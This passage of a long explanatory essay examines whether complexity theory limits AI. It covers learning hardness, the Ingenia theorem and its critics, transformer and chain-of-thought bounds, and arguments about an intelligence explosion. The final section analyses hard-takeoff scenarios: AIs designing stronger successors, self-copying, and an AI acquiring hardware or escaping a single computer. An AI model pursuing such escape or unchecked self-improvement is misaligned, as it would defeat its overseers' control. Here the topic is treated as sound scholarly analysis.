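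If answers may be off by 0.001, about the accuracy of an average over a million examples, then zero is an acceptable answer to each query for all but at most a million of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible parities. Each query therefore rules out at most a million parities, and the learner may need more than 10²⁴ queries.

Gaussian elimination finds the subset from little more than 100 examples, since each example is an equation. The limit on queries therefore applies only to learners that rely on averages. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that gradient descent can escape it by processing examples one at a time. With a specially designed network, it can learn in polynomial time anything that some other algorithm can. (If a tenth of the labels are wrong, Gaussian elimination fails as well, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method.)

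More recent theorems show that gradient training can succeed when the examples include intermediate steps. Suppose the secret subset contains bits 3, 17, 40 and 77 out of 100. There are 3.9 million subsets of four bits, and no single bit or pair helps predict the answer. If each example also shows the parity of bits 3 and 17 and the parity of bits 40 and 77, the learner only has to find the right pairs among 4,950. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2025 that a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, can learn such parities from these examples in a single training step. Gradient training takes much longer without the intermediate steps.

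Nirmit Joshi, Vardi and colleagues proved a more general result in the same year. They described a simple class of step-by-step programs that can express any polynomial-time computation. A fast algorithm can learn these programs from examples that show every step, and the number of examples it needs doesn't grow with the number of steps.

Valiant's model guarantees nothing about inputs from a different distribution than the training examples, such as longer inputs. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) discusses experiments in which researchers trained transformers to add or multiply large numbers. The experiments brought major advances, but no model generalised perfectly to longer numbers, even though the researchers had simplified the task. In one experiment, McLeish and colleagues trained transformers on numbers of up to 20 digits and reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit additions.

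### What no-free-lunch theorems average over

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, as a limit on all machine learning. Suppose a company predicts whether an order will be late using only three yes-or-no facts about it. There are then eight kinds of order, and the company has seen five of them. The other three kinds can be late or on time in eight combinations. If all eight combinations are equally likely, any set of predictions is right for 1.5 of the three kinds on average, so every learner does equally well on the kinds it hasn't seen.

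The theorem averages over all possible rules with equal weight, and by Shannon's counting argument nearly all of them need enormous circuits. Late deliveries depend on things like rain and traffic, so rules that need enormous circuits are irrelevant to the company. To beat chance on new cases, a learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some rules over others. The theorem doesn't show that the right bias for a particular task is hard to find.

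### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from records of human behaviour. They call her task AI-by-Learning. A distribution D produces pairs (s, b), where s is a situation, written as a string of n bits, and b is something a human might do in it, written as a string of m bits. B is the set of all 2^m possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset appropriate in situation s.

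Dr. Ingenia receives a whole number K and can draw as many samples from D as she has time for. She must find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A such that, with probability at least δ(n),

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A behaves appropriately in a random situation, and |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a random behaviour would be appropriate. δ and ε only have to be non-negligible, meaning that each is at least 1/n^d for some constant d once n is large enough. If d = 1 and situations are 1,000 bits long, Dr. Ingenia may fail in 999 of 1,000 attempts, and a successful program needs to beat chance by only 0.1 percentage points.

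A strength of the paper is that its theorem excludes even very poor approximations, not only perfect solutions. Its other assumptions also make the task easier: the data contain no errors, Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, present or future, and a program that meets the requirement is guaranteed to exist.

### From Perfect-vs-Chance to AI-by-Learning

The proof relies on a theorem that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022. In the problem Perfect-vs-Chance, we can sample pairs (x, y) from a distribution, where x has n bits and y is a single bit. We also get a number k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

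1. Some efficient program of size at most k always predicts y correctly from x.
2. No program of size at most k is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is now a constant between 0 and 1.

For n = 1,000 and δ = 1/2, the best program in case 2 beats a coin toss by at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Hirahara proved that determining which case holds is NP-hard under randomised reductions, so no fast algorithm can do it unless every NP problem has a fast randomised algorithm.

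In outline, his reduction splits each bit y into encrypted pieces, each with its own long random key. Only certain combinations of pieces reveal y. A short program has room for only a few keys, and deciding whether any set that small is sufficient is NP-hard.

The second reduction, from Perfect-vs-Chance to AI-by-Learning, assumes that a fast learning method M for AI-by-Learning exists:

1. Treat the strings x as situations and the bits y as behaviours, and set K = k. Chance level is then 1/2.
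2. Run M on samples from the distribution to get a program A.
3. Measure how often A is right on fresh samples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "case 1". Otherwise, answer "case 2".

In case 1 a good program exists, and each run of M has a probability of at least δ(n) of finding one that beats chance. In case 2 no program of permitted size noticeably beats chance. If n is 1,000 and both δ(n) and ε(n) are 1/1,000, then running M 5,000 times and testing each resulting program on 36 million samples identifies the correct case more than 99% of the time. M would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. The authors conclude that no such method exists and call this the Ingenia theorem.

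The length limit k matters more than the informal description suggests, because AI companies don't need the shortest possible network. In case 2, a program longer than k might still predict perfectly, so this reduction doesn't exclude a fast learner whose programs are twice as long as necessary. Hirahara's full theorem allows some extra length, but he points out that allowing slightly more would rule out Heuristica, the possible world in which NP problems are hard only on rare instances, and nobody has managed to do that.

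The theorem concerns the time needed to find a good short program, so it doesn't support the paper's further claim that scaling up would take an astronomical number of samples. The counting argument about programs of 10,000 bits shows that a modest number of samples is enough to identify such a program.

### Guerzhoy's objection

The main problem is the definition of D. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the paper claiming the proof introduces D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof needs D to be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. The reduction runs M on the distributions of Perfect-vs-Chance, and a method that learns human behaviour may fail on those. The appendix to the paper claiming the proof requires M to work "regardless of the distribution", which makes the proof valid.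 But AI-by-Learning then means learning any fast rule from examples, which theorists have known since the 1980s to be infeasible under standard assumptions.

Guerzhoy shows that the same argument would rule out learning tasks that are known to be learnable. Nothing in the proof is specific to humans, so it would also show that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, is intractable. In 2012 a neural network learned to do this well, choosing the right label out of 1,000 for roughly six photographs in ten. The proof would also apply to learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivial.

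The low standard for success leads to a similar problem. Suppose a program answers every question with "I don't know". People could plausibly give this answer to at least one question in ten, whereas a random string of 1,000 bits is almost never an appropriate answer. The program therefore beats chance by about ten percentage points, far more than Dr. Ingenia needs when n is 1,000. The formal task may need no learning when the behaviour is that of real people, so the hardness in the theorem has to come from other distributions.

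The authors argue in defence that cognition is a form of computation, so D must be a distribution that a fast program can sample from. Guerzhoy replies that this condition excludes too little, because it allows distributions full of strings no human would produce and distributions in which a cryptographic hash function generates the behaviour. Human chess moves, by contrast, follow the rules of chess. He compares the proof to calling a particular SAT formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, even though the formula might have only two alternatives per clause, which would make it easy.

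Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper. The authors don't seem to have published a reply.

### Could the proof be repaired?

A repaired proof would need either a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has, or some part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. For example, people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, and their results might be as hard to predict as the output of a cipher.

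Guerzhoy raises two difficulties with this idea. If the data include the intermediate steps people write down, learning may become easy, and the theorem of Joshi and colleagues supports him here. If the data leave those steps out, the task may be unnatural. For example, when a message is encrypted with a secret random key as long as the message, neither a machine nor a human can predict the encrypted message without the key. Convincing examples of such messages are easy to produce, though, because they look exactly like random strings.

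A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias. Networks designed for images learn from photographs much more easily than the difficulty of searching through all programs would suggest. Engineers may or may not be able to find a suitable bias for human behaviour, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that they can. He agrees with the authors that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

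"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" extends its theorem to separate abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. It argues that engineers can't build these one by one and then combine them, because doing so would give a fast method for the whole task. But that argument presupposes that the whole task is intractable. The ImageNet example shows that useful parts of an ability such as perception can be learnable even if the theorem covers the general problem.

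### Testing the prediction

Van Rooij and colleagues write that AI systems' performance cannot scale up to situations of human-level complexity. They predict that any system built in the next few decades will almost certainly be nothing like a human mind, or even like one coherent part of it. We can compare this prediction with later evidence. They attribute apparent successes to weak testing, arguing that systems look human-like in casual tests but that the difference shows in more rigorous ones.

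Mathematical research is a good test of AI reasoning because a proof can be checked line by line. In 2026 AI systems found the new hardness proofs for vertex cover and many of OpenAI's Lean-checked results, so they have improved enough to solve problems that experts had failed to solve.

The authors could answer that Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the system thinks like a mathematician. That is true, and *Beyond Statistical Learning* gives them some support. It observes that researchers have found new failures of the same kind after each round of progress, and it doubts that the advances are fundamental. But this answer narrows the prediction from what AI systems can do to how closely they resemble humans. It also makes the prediction hard to refute, since the authors can treat any success as evidence that the test was too easy. To make it testable, they would have to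 say in advance which test a human-like system should pass.

They also write that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, which is compatible with excellent performance. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible situations of 1,000 bits, so a system that is right in 99% of them is wrong in about 10²⁹⁹.

### The argument from evolution

Evolution produced human brains without any engineer, which suggests that producing them isn't intractable. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, presents this as a dilemma for people who believe that the mind is physical. If producing organisms with human-level language is intractable when P ≠ NP, then the fact that it happened on Earth means that either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to accept such an event.

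A simpler way out is to reject the supposition. P ≠ NP would make the general problem hard, but evolution had to succeed only in the environments that Earth provided. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* illustrates the difference. It proves that finding a good set of simple decision rules for an organism's environment is intractable in general, even if the rules evolve along with the environment. If this result is a reason to think that engineers must fail, it is equally a reason to think that evolution should have failed.

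The usual reply is that we could only find ourselves on a planet where evolution produced human-level minds, however unlikely that was. Suppose each planet has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, of producing them. Even 10²⁴ planets would then almost certainly produce none, but such minds would still arise on a few planets in a large enough universe. Our existence therefore tells us little about how likely evolution was to produce us.

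The reply applies only to successes that our existence depends on. Octopuses and crows also solve unfamiliar problems, and the octopus lineage separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, when our common ancestor had at most a very simple brain. Flexible learning is therefore probably not an exponentially rare accident. This argument doesn't extend to human language, which evolved only once as far as we know.

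Children provide more direct evidence. A child observes what people do in various situations and within a few years behaves like a human in new ones. This is Dr. Ingenia's task with real human behaviour as D, and billions of children have succeeded at it, so human behaviour isn't one of the distributions from which no physical system can learn. A learner with the right inductive bias can learn it, and the inherited part of a child's bias has to fit into a genome of about three billion letters, or less than a gigabyte. This doesn't show that engineers can find an equivalent bias, since evolution had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms to find this one.

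### The theorem and the six conditions

The Ingenia theorem meets two of the six conditions for a limit on AI capability.

1. Approximation: met. The theorem excludes fast methods that rarely succeed and whose programs barely beat chance.

2. Task: not met. The theorem concerns a method that must learn from every distribution a fast program can sample, within an exact limit on program length. Building a human-like AI involves one family of distributions and no such limit.

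3. Assumption: met, in the usual conditional sense. The theorem assumes that some NP problems have no fast randomised algorithm, which most theorists believe. It doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it survives if that hypothesis is false.

4. Instances: not met. The theorem measures performance on average over situations, but it proves hardness only for the worst distributions. Hirahara's reduction produces encrypted data, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is similarly hard to learn.

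5. Size: not met. The theorem gives no number of steps for situations of any fixed length, so the authors' forecast for the next few decades doesn't follow from it.

6. Consequence: not met. Dr. Ingenia can only observe random samples of behaviour, while real systems can also try things and see what happens. This can make a large difference. Finite automata are hard to learn from random examples if RSA is secure, but Dana Angluin proved in 1987 that a fast algorithm can learn them if it may also choose inputs and see the answers. Such questions don't help with every class of rules. But an AI system that looks for proofs can have each attempt checked by Lean, and it doesn't have to resemble a human mathematician to find one.

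## Limits claimed for language models

The Ingenia theorem is about the search for a good program. Other theorems apply to any trained language model, whatever its weights. A language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Some of these theorems are sound but narrow. Sikka and Sikka make a much broader claim, that AI agents must fail on any task that needs more than a certain amount of computation, but their proof doesn't work.

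### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token using attention, a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. A longer text requires more computation in each layer, but the number of layers is the same whether the text has 100 tokens or 100,000.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines TC⁰ as the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with NOT, AND, OR and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and all gates except NOT can take any number of inputs. If a transformer stores its numbers in a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the text, a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. The circuit needs majority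 gates to compute the transformer's averages. If the number of bits is fixed, a single pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is defined the same way but without majority gates.

Every problem in TC⁰ is in P, but nobody has proved that the two classes differ. Using this limit to show that one pass can't solve some problem in P therefore requires a further assumption.

Suppose we rearrange a row of five parcels by following a list of n instructions. Doing this one instruction at a time is easy. We can also combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, which reduces 1,000 instructions to one in ten rounds, but the number of rounds still grows with n. NC¹ is the class of problems solvable by circuits with two inputs per gate and depth that grows like log n. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can always find the final order.

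The same assumption also limits how well a transformer can guess. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a result by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola about the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. A transformer that makes a constant number of passes over a long random list of these rearrangements finds the combined result barely more often than the one time in 60 expected from random guessing.

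He and colleagues also trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement solved lists of all these lengths, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those written results. Models without written steps solved only short lists, though adding layers let them solve somewhat longer ones.

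### What written steps add

A model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, by adding each new token to its input and running again. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* how the length of this chain determines what a transformer can compute. For an input of length n, about log n tokens add little. A number of tokens proportional to n is enough to simulate any finite automaton, including one that tracks the five parcels. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

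In the proof, a transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer outputs a token that records the new state, the symbol written, and whether the machine moves left or right. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get the current position, then finds the symbol last written there. A computation of t steps therefore takes about t tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input.

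This construction assumes a slightly idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves, without unproved assumptions, that longer chains of thought allow transformers to solve strictly more problems. For example, some problems need more than a constant times n tokens but can be solved with about n^1.01. Combining the simulations directly with the time hierarchy theorem shows only that t⁹ tokens can solve more problems than t. The paper narrows this gap by padding the inputs with filler characters.

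A transformer with a long enough chain of thought is therefore subject to the same limits as any other program. If P ≠ NP, it cannot solve an NP-hard problem with a chain of polynomial length, and the approximation limits for clique and set cover also apply.

### Looking up a fact by way of another

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) studied a common task called function composition. Suppose a prompt lists the parcel that each of 10,000 customers is waiting for, and then the locker that holds each parcel. To find a customer's locker, the model has to look up the customer's parcel first.

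A single layer has trouble with this because it processes both lists at the same time. When it summarises the locker list for the position where the answer must appear, that position doesn't yet contain the parcel's name, so the summary must describe the whole locker list. A random list of n lockers takes n log n bits to describe, but if the layer has H attention heads, each producing d numbers of p bits, the summary has only H(d + 1)p bits.

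With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the summary has 66,048 bits, while the list of 10,000 lockers needs about 132,900. The theorem implies that the layer gives a wrong answer at least 16% of the time, averaged over random lists and questions. It gives no minimum error rate for lists with up to about 5,300 entries.

The theorem covers only one layer, as Peng and colleagues emphasise, and large language models have dozens. With two layers, the first can find the parcel and the second can find the locker. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extends the idea to any fixed number of layers, L, with a task of L successive lookups that a small transformer can solve with L + 1 layers but not with L. A single layer can also solve it by writing out L intermediate steps. The result was the first lower bound for several layers that doesn't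 depend on an unproved assumption. According to *Indexing* (2026), no such bound is known for transformers that compute with unlimited precision.

However, Chen and colleagues' result does not apply to prompts of realistic length. It applies when Hdp is at most n to the power 1/2^(4L). In our example Hdp is 65,536, or 2¹⁶, so with two layers the prompt would need at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens for the result to apply.

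### How long a chain has to be

Other theorems set a minimum length for the chain. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model in which only a fixed amount of information can pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part each time the model produces a token. It proves that three tasks then need a number of tokens at least proportional to the input's size. Two of these tasks are deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros and deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network.

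In tests, GPT-5.2 used roughly twice as many tokens when the input was twice as long, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more. Performance fell substantially when the researchers set the token limit too low. Long inputs therefore require many tokens, but the number grows slowly enough that the tasks remain feasible.

Counting ones and zeros takes a single majority gate, so the TC⁰ limit does not rule out a transformer doing it in one pass. Practical models may be weaker than that limit suggests. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about parity and multiplication, which are also in TC⁰, but which transformers seem to need written steps to compute.

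### Sikka and Sikka's argument

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that a model reading N tokens, each represented by d numbers, performs about N²·d operations, so it can't correctly carry out a task that requires more. They conclude that a language model, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" if the prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N. Landymore, in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, reports that nobody had peer-reviewed the paper when Wired brought it to wide attention.

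The main mistake is to treat the computation for one token as the computation for a whole answer. Sikka and Sikka measured 109,243,372,873 operations for the model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on any 17-token prompt, or about 6.4 billion per token. The model performs at least that many operations for each token it writes, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes more than 6 × 10¹³ operations, almost 600 times their figure. A longer answer takes more, so the length of the prompt doesn't limit the total.

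Their measurement also doesn't fit their formula. This model represents each token by 3,072 numbers, so N²·d is about 890,000, and the measured number is about 120,000 times as large. For short prompts, most of the computation is multiplication by the model's 3.2 billion weights. Sikka and Sikka mention a term for this computation but leave it out because they expect prompts to be long.

Their proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which is about a specially constructed problem and doesn't show that the tasks in their examples are hard. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) similarly warns that the practical implications of theorems proved by diagonalisation need careful discussion.

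Some of the examples fail by Sikka and Sikka's own standard. They count n³ steps for multiplying two n × n matrices. But a prompt containing two 100 × 100 matrices has at least 20,000 tokens, so N² alone is 400 million, while the school method takes only a million multiplications. They also argue that a model can't say how many strings of k tokens exist when there are n tokens to choose from. Listing all the strings does take exponential time, for people and computers as well, but the number of strings is n^k, which can be computed with a hundred doublings when there are two tokens and the strings have length 100.

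Tomlinson and colleagues describe a sound version of the argument. If every algorithm for a problem needs at least t(n) steps, and one pass of the transformer takes about n² steps, then a chain that solves the problem must have at least about t(n)/n² tokens. Applying this to a specific problem requires a lower bound t(n) for that problem, and they call useful bounds of this kind "virtually nonexistent".

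### The 20-city example

Sikka and Sikka also argue that agents can't reliably check each other's work. Their example is verifying that a given round trip through 20 cities is the shortest. They say that without heuristics, approximations or precomputed bounds, an agent would have to compare the trip with about 10¹⁷ others.

The Held–Karp method avoids this comparison and finds the exact length of the shortest trip without any of the aids they exclude. The agent then only needs to check whether the given trip has this length. The method takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps, which for 20 cities is 400 × 1,048,576, or about 4 × 10⁸. This is about 1/260 of the 1.09 × 10¹¹ operations they measured for a 17-token prompt.

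This comparison shows that the example isn't above their threshold, but it doesn't show that a language model runs Held–Karp internally. A model's operations are mostly multiplications by fixed weights, and training may never have produced weights that carry out anything like this method. Held–Karp also has to solve small sets of cities before larger ones, so the number of layers matters as well as the number of operations.

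Writing the method out in full isn't practical either. Even at one token per step, the chain would be 400 million tokens long, while the context windows that Sikka and Sikka mention hold about a million.

### Reasoning models, teams and tools

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, can overcome the limit. They argue that each step still has the same complexity, and that models cannot write nearly enough tokens for many complex tasks.

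Merrill and Sabharwal's results answer the first point, because many simple steps together can carry out a computation that no single step can. The second point is correct for some tasks. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which Sikka and Sikka cite, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so a model would have to write out 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. But this limit depends on how many tokens the model can write, so it doesn't follow from the length of the prompt.

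They also concede that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". This undermines their conclusion about agents, because an agent typically calls a model many times and passes the results of earlier calls to later ones. If two models can do more by exchanging text, one model can also do more by reading its own earlier output.

Tools make an even larger difference. An agent that can run code only has to write the Held–Karp program, which takes a few dozen lines however many cities there are. A computer running a billion steps per second solves the 20-city problem in less than half a second. The agent may make a mistake in the program, but it can test it on maps small enough to check by listing every trip.

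The remaining limits come from the computer and the method. At the same speed, Held–Karp would take about 20 days for 40 cities, so the agent would do better to use a program like Concorde.

### Predictions and results in 2026

The theorems about single passes predict that models need their written steps for some tasks, and the experiments on rearrangements are consistent with this. He and colleagues also tested open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Erasing the chain of thought lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the whole chain.

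These results are weaker evidence for the theory than the experiments on rearrangements are. Nobody knows how well a single pass could do on these mathematics problems, and a model trained to rely on a chain of thought may do badly without one even when the problem doesn't require it.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports doubts about whether a model's written reasoning accurately records what it computed, and says that much of that reasoning can be removed. This is compatible with the theorems, which imply that some tasks require information in the chain of thought but don't require the chain to be readable, faithful to the computation or as short as possible.

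Evidence so far counts against Sikka and Sikka's prediction about agents. AI agents helped write the code used to factor RSA-260. The factoring took far more computation than any model uses to read a prompt, but other programs did it, and the result can be checked with one multiplication. Similarly, Lean could check many of the mathematical proofs that OpenAI's models produced, so no language model had to be trusted to verify those proofs.

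The tests by Tomlinson and colleagues fit the milder prediction that models without tools make mistakes in long calculations when they can't write enough steps.

### The six conditions

The table applies the six conditions for a limit on AI capability to both kinds of result.

| Condition | Theorems about a single pass | Sikka and Sikka's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | Met for the rearrangement task, where a single pass barely beats guessing | Not met: it covers only exact answers |
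| Task | Met only when the model has to answer at once | Not met: the hierarchy theorem doesn't cover the tasks in the examples |
| Assumption | Met: TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ for rearrangements, none for function composition | Met for the hierarchy theorem, which needs no assumption |
| Instances | Met for random rearrangements and random lists, unknown for ordinary prompts | Not met: the hierarchy theorem guarantees only that some inputs are hard |
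| Size | Met for lookups with one layer, not for the bound on several layers | Not met: the 20-city problem is below the threshold |
| Consequence | Not met if the model can write out steps or run code | Not met: longer answers, repeated calls and programs all avoid the limit |

The theorems about single passes matter most when someone restricts the model to save time or money. Suppose the delivery company wants the model to say instantly which van has a certain parcel after 200 transfers between vans. The model may fail, even though it could easily answer correctly by writing down the parcel's location after each transfer. The company can test this by asking the same questions with and without written steps, using lists of transfers of different lengths.

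## From hard problems to limited consequences

Even a theorem that met the first five conditions would leave open whether an AI system that can't do a task, even roughly, could still reach the result people wanted from it. For example, if a language model loses track of a parcel after 200 transfers, the company can still find it, because the drivers can scan every parcel they hand over.

Ramez Naam's argument is about a task that seems hard to avoid, designing a more capable AI.

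### The square law

Naam made the argument in two guest posts for the novelist Charlie Stross, and Hertling (2014) replied that February in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. Naam wanted to refute the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which AIs design successively better AIs and far exceed human abilities within a very short time.

He started from computational chemistry, where the running time of even the fastest and least accurate methods grows as N². *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes his conclusion, drawn by analogy, that if designing intelligence is also an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

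To get this figure, we set the team's capability at 1 and assume that designing a mind of capability N takes N² units of work and that a designer of capability c can do c units. The AI has capability 2, so it can design a mind of capability √2, or 1.41, which is about 70% of its own. But on these assumptions the team can only design a mind of capability 1, so it could never have built the AI.

Naam's second post starts instead from a mind of capability 1 that can design one of capability 2. If difficulty grows as the square, the first mind can do four units of work. The new mind can do eight units and design one of capability √8, or 2.83, which is 41% better than itself. Later generations reach 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83, approaching 4. There is no runaway, but the AIs end up nearly four times as capable as the team that started the process.

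Even this ceiling exists only if every generation starts from scratch and has the same amount of time. If each generation instead builds on earlier work, it only has to do the additional work. Reaching capability 10 takes 100 units of work in total and reaching 11 takes 121, so the step takes 21 units. A mind of capability 10, which does 10 units a year, needs 2.1 years for it. The step from 100 to 101 takes 201 units, which a mind of capability 100 does in 2.01 years. Capability therefore rises by about 1 every two years and never levels off.

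Time also limits the most extreme forecasts. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth towards infinity at a finite date is impossible unless the time each round of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero.

None of this arithmetic uses a hardness theorem. A problem that takes N² steps is in P, which theorists count as easy. Naam added that the difficulty might grow exponentially, as the running time does for the best known exact methods for the travelling salesman problem. But nobody has stated "design a more capable AI" as a formal problem, so no theorem gives its difficulty.

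### Gwern's reconstruction

Gwern fills in the eight steps that lead from hard problems to small consequences. Steps 6 and 8 are conclusions, and the other six are premises.

| Premise | Gwern's objection |
|---|---|
| 1. Most tasks an intelligent agent faces are in difficult complexity classes | The proofs are about exact, general, worst-case solutions, and agents can use approximation, randomness or special structure, or change the problem |
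| 2. Such tasks can be solved only at small sizes | Programs already solve some very large instances |
| 3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger instances than others | Better code, special chips and more hardware can multiply the size an agent can handle |
| 4. Solving slightly larger instances earns only slightly more | In a competition, a small advantage can decide who wins |
| 5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences | Small advantages can compound, like interest |
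| 7. If each AI has small consequences, so do all AIs together | Software can run in as many copies as the hardware allows |

The argument depends on all six premises, so a single false one defeats it. Solver records and the approximation schemes for problems like knapsack show that premises 1 and 2 are false as general claims. But defeating an argument for small consequences doesn't show that the consequences will be large. To show that, Gwern's other objections would have to hold in the real world, and several of them need evidence that the essay doesn't provide.

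For example, if difficulty grows as the square of capability, a million times the computing power allows a mind a thousand times as capable. If each further unit of capability doubles the work, the same hardware adds only 20 units. Gwern doesn't establish which case is closer to the truth. He also assumes that a capable AI could get the hardware, and asks how intelligent an AI could be if it can't escape from a single computer. Whether it could get the hardware depends on chip prices, the electricity supply and how well the owners guard their machines, as well as on the AI's intelligence.

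Redefining the problem has better support, though only case by case. If warehouse owners can't build a robot that finds its way like a person, they can paint lines or barcodes on the floor. A self-driving car can make up for poorer vision with laser sensors that would distract a human driver. Gwern generalises from such cases with a remark attributed to John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. The complexity researcher lazygraduatestudent objects that solving Go is intractable without being unstable, so there is nothing to control. Someone who relies on redefining the problem has to name the substitute for the task at hand and show that it works.

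### What copies can add

Gwern also answers the 70% figure by pointing out that an AI could copy itself, using almost no resources, and the new AI would be exactly as intelligent as the old one. This refutes the idea that each generation must be weaker than the last. Copying doesn't produce a stronger AI, though, unless many copies together can do what one can't.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that adding more researchers can always make up for lower ability. In the standard economic model of research, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead uses a model in which research consists of many different tasks. AI can do some of them, but more work on those only partly makes up for too little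 work on the others.

This limits how much copies of an AI can raise research output, and the limit depends on how many of the tasks the AI still can't do. Using the paper's estimate of how well tasks can substitute for one another, unlimited copies of an AI that can do half the tasks would raise output at most about sixfold. Even if all the human researchers moved to the other half, their progress on it would limit total output. If the AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times the original output.

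Experiments with teams of agents are another reason for caution. Naam reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. He has less experimental data than he would like, and dividing the work better could change the result.

### Small advantages

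Gwern's main example of a decisive advantage comes from chess ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882 and the program Komodo's in 2016 was 3358, a difference of 476 points, so Komodo should score 94%. If we treat this as its chance of winning each game and ignore draws, Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

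An advantage of 94% to 6% is large, however, so a lead of 35 points, which gives the stronger player a 55% chance of winning each game, is a better test of the claim. With that lead, the stronger player wins 59% of five-game matches, 84% of 101-game matches and 99.9% of 1,001-game matches. A small advantage therefore makes victory nearly certain if the contest has many rounds, the advantage lasts, and only the overall result counts.

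In another example, Gwern argues that a shipping company would gain a lot by removing the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its planning, because its profit is only a few per cent of its revenue. Suppose our delivery company has revenue of €100 million, profit of €3 million and driving costs of €20 million. Routes that are 1% shorter would save it up to €200,000, which is nearly 7% of its profit.

But suppose its routes are already within 0.05% of the shortest, about as close as the best known world tour. Even a perfect planner would then save at most €10,000, or 0.3% of profit. The advantage is worth little here because the problem is easy to approximate, so Premise 4 can be true of a task for the opposite of the reason the argument gives.

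Larger advantages may also change little for a while. In July 2026 the economist Noah Smith wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, that AI was improving rapidly in every kind of mental work while the world, apart from a boom in data centres, remained much the same.

Gwern also argues against premise 4 by comparing animals. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's, and each additional neuron seems to have added less than the one before. Humans nevertheless transformed the planet, which is good evidence that large consequences are possible despite diminishing returns. It is weaker evidence about how quickly those consequences follow, since human brains reached roughly their present size long before anyone farmed or built cities. Much of the effect came from knowledge that people accumulated over many generations. AI systems might accumulate knowledge faster, or they might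 have to wait for experiments as people do.

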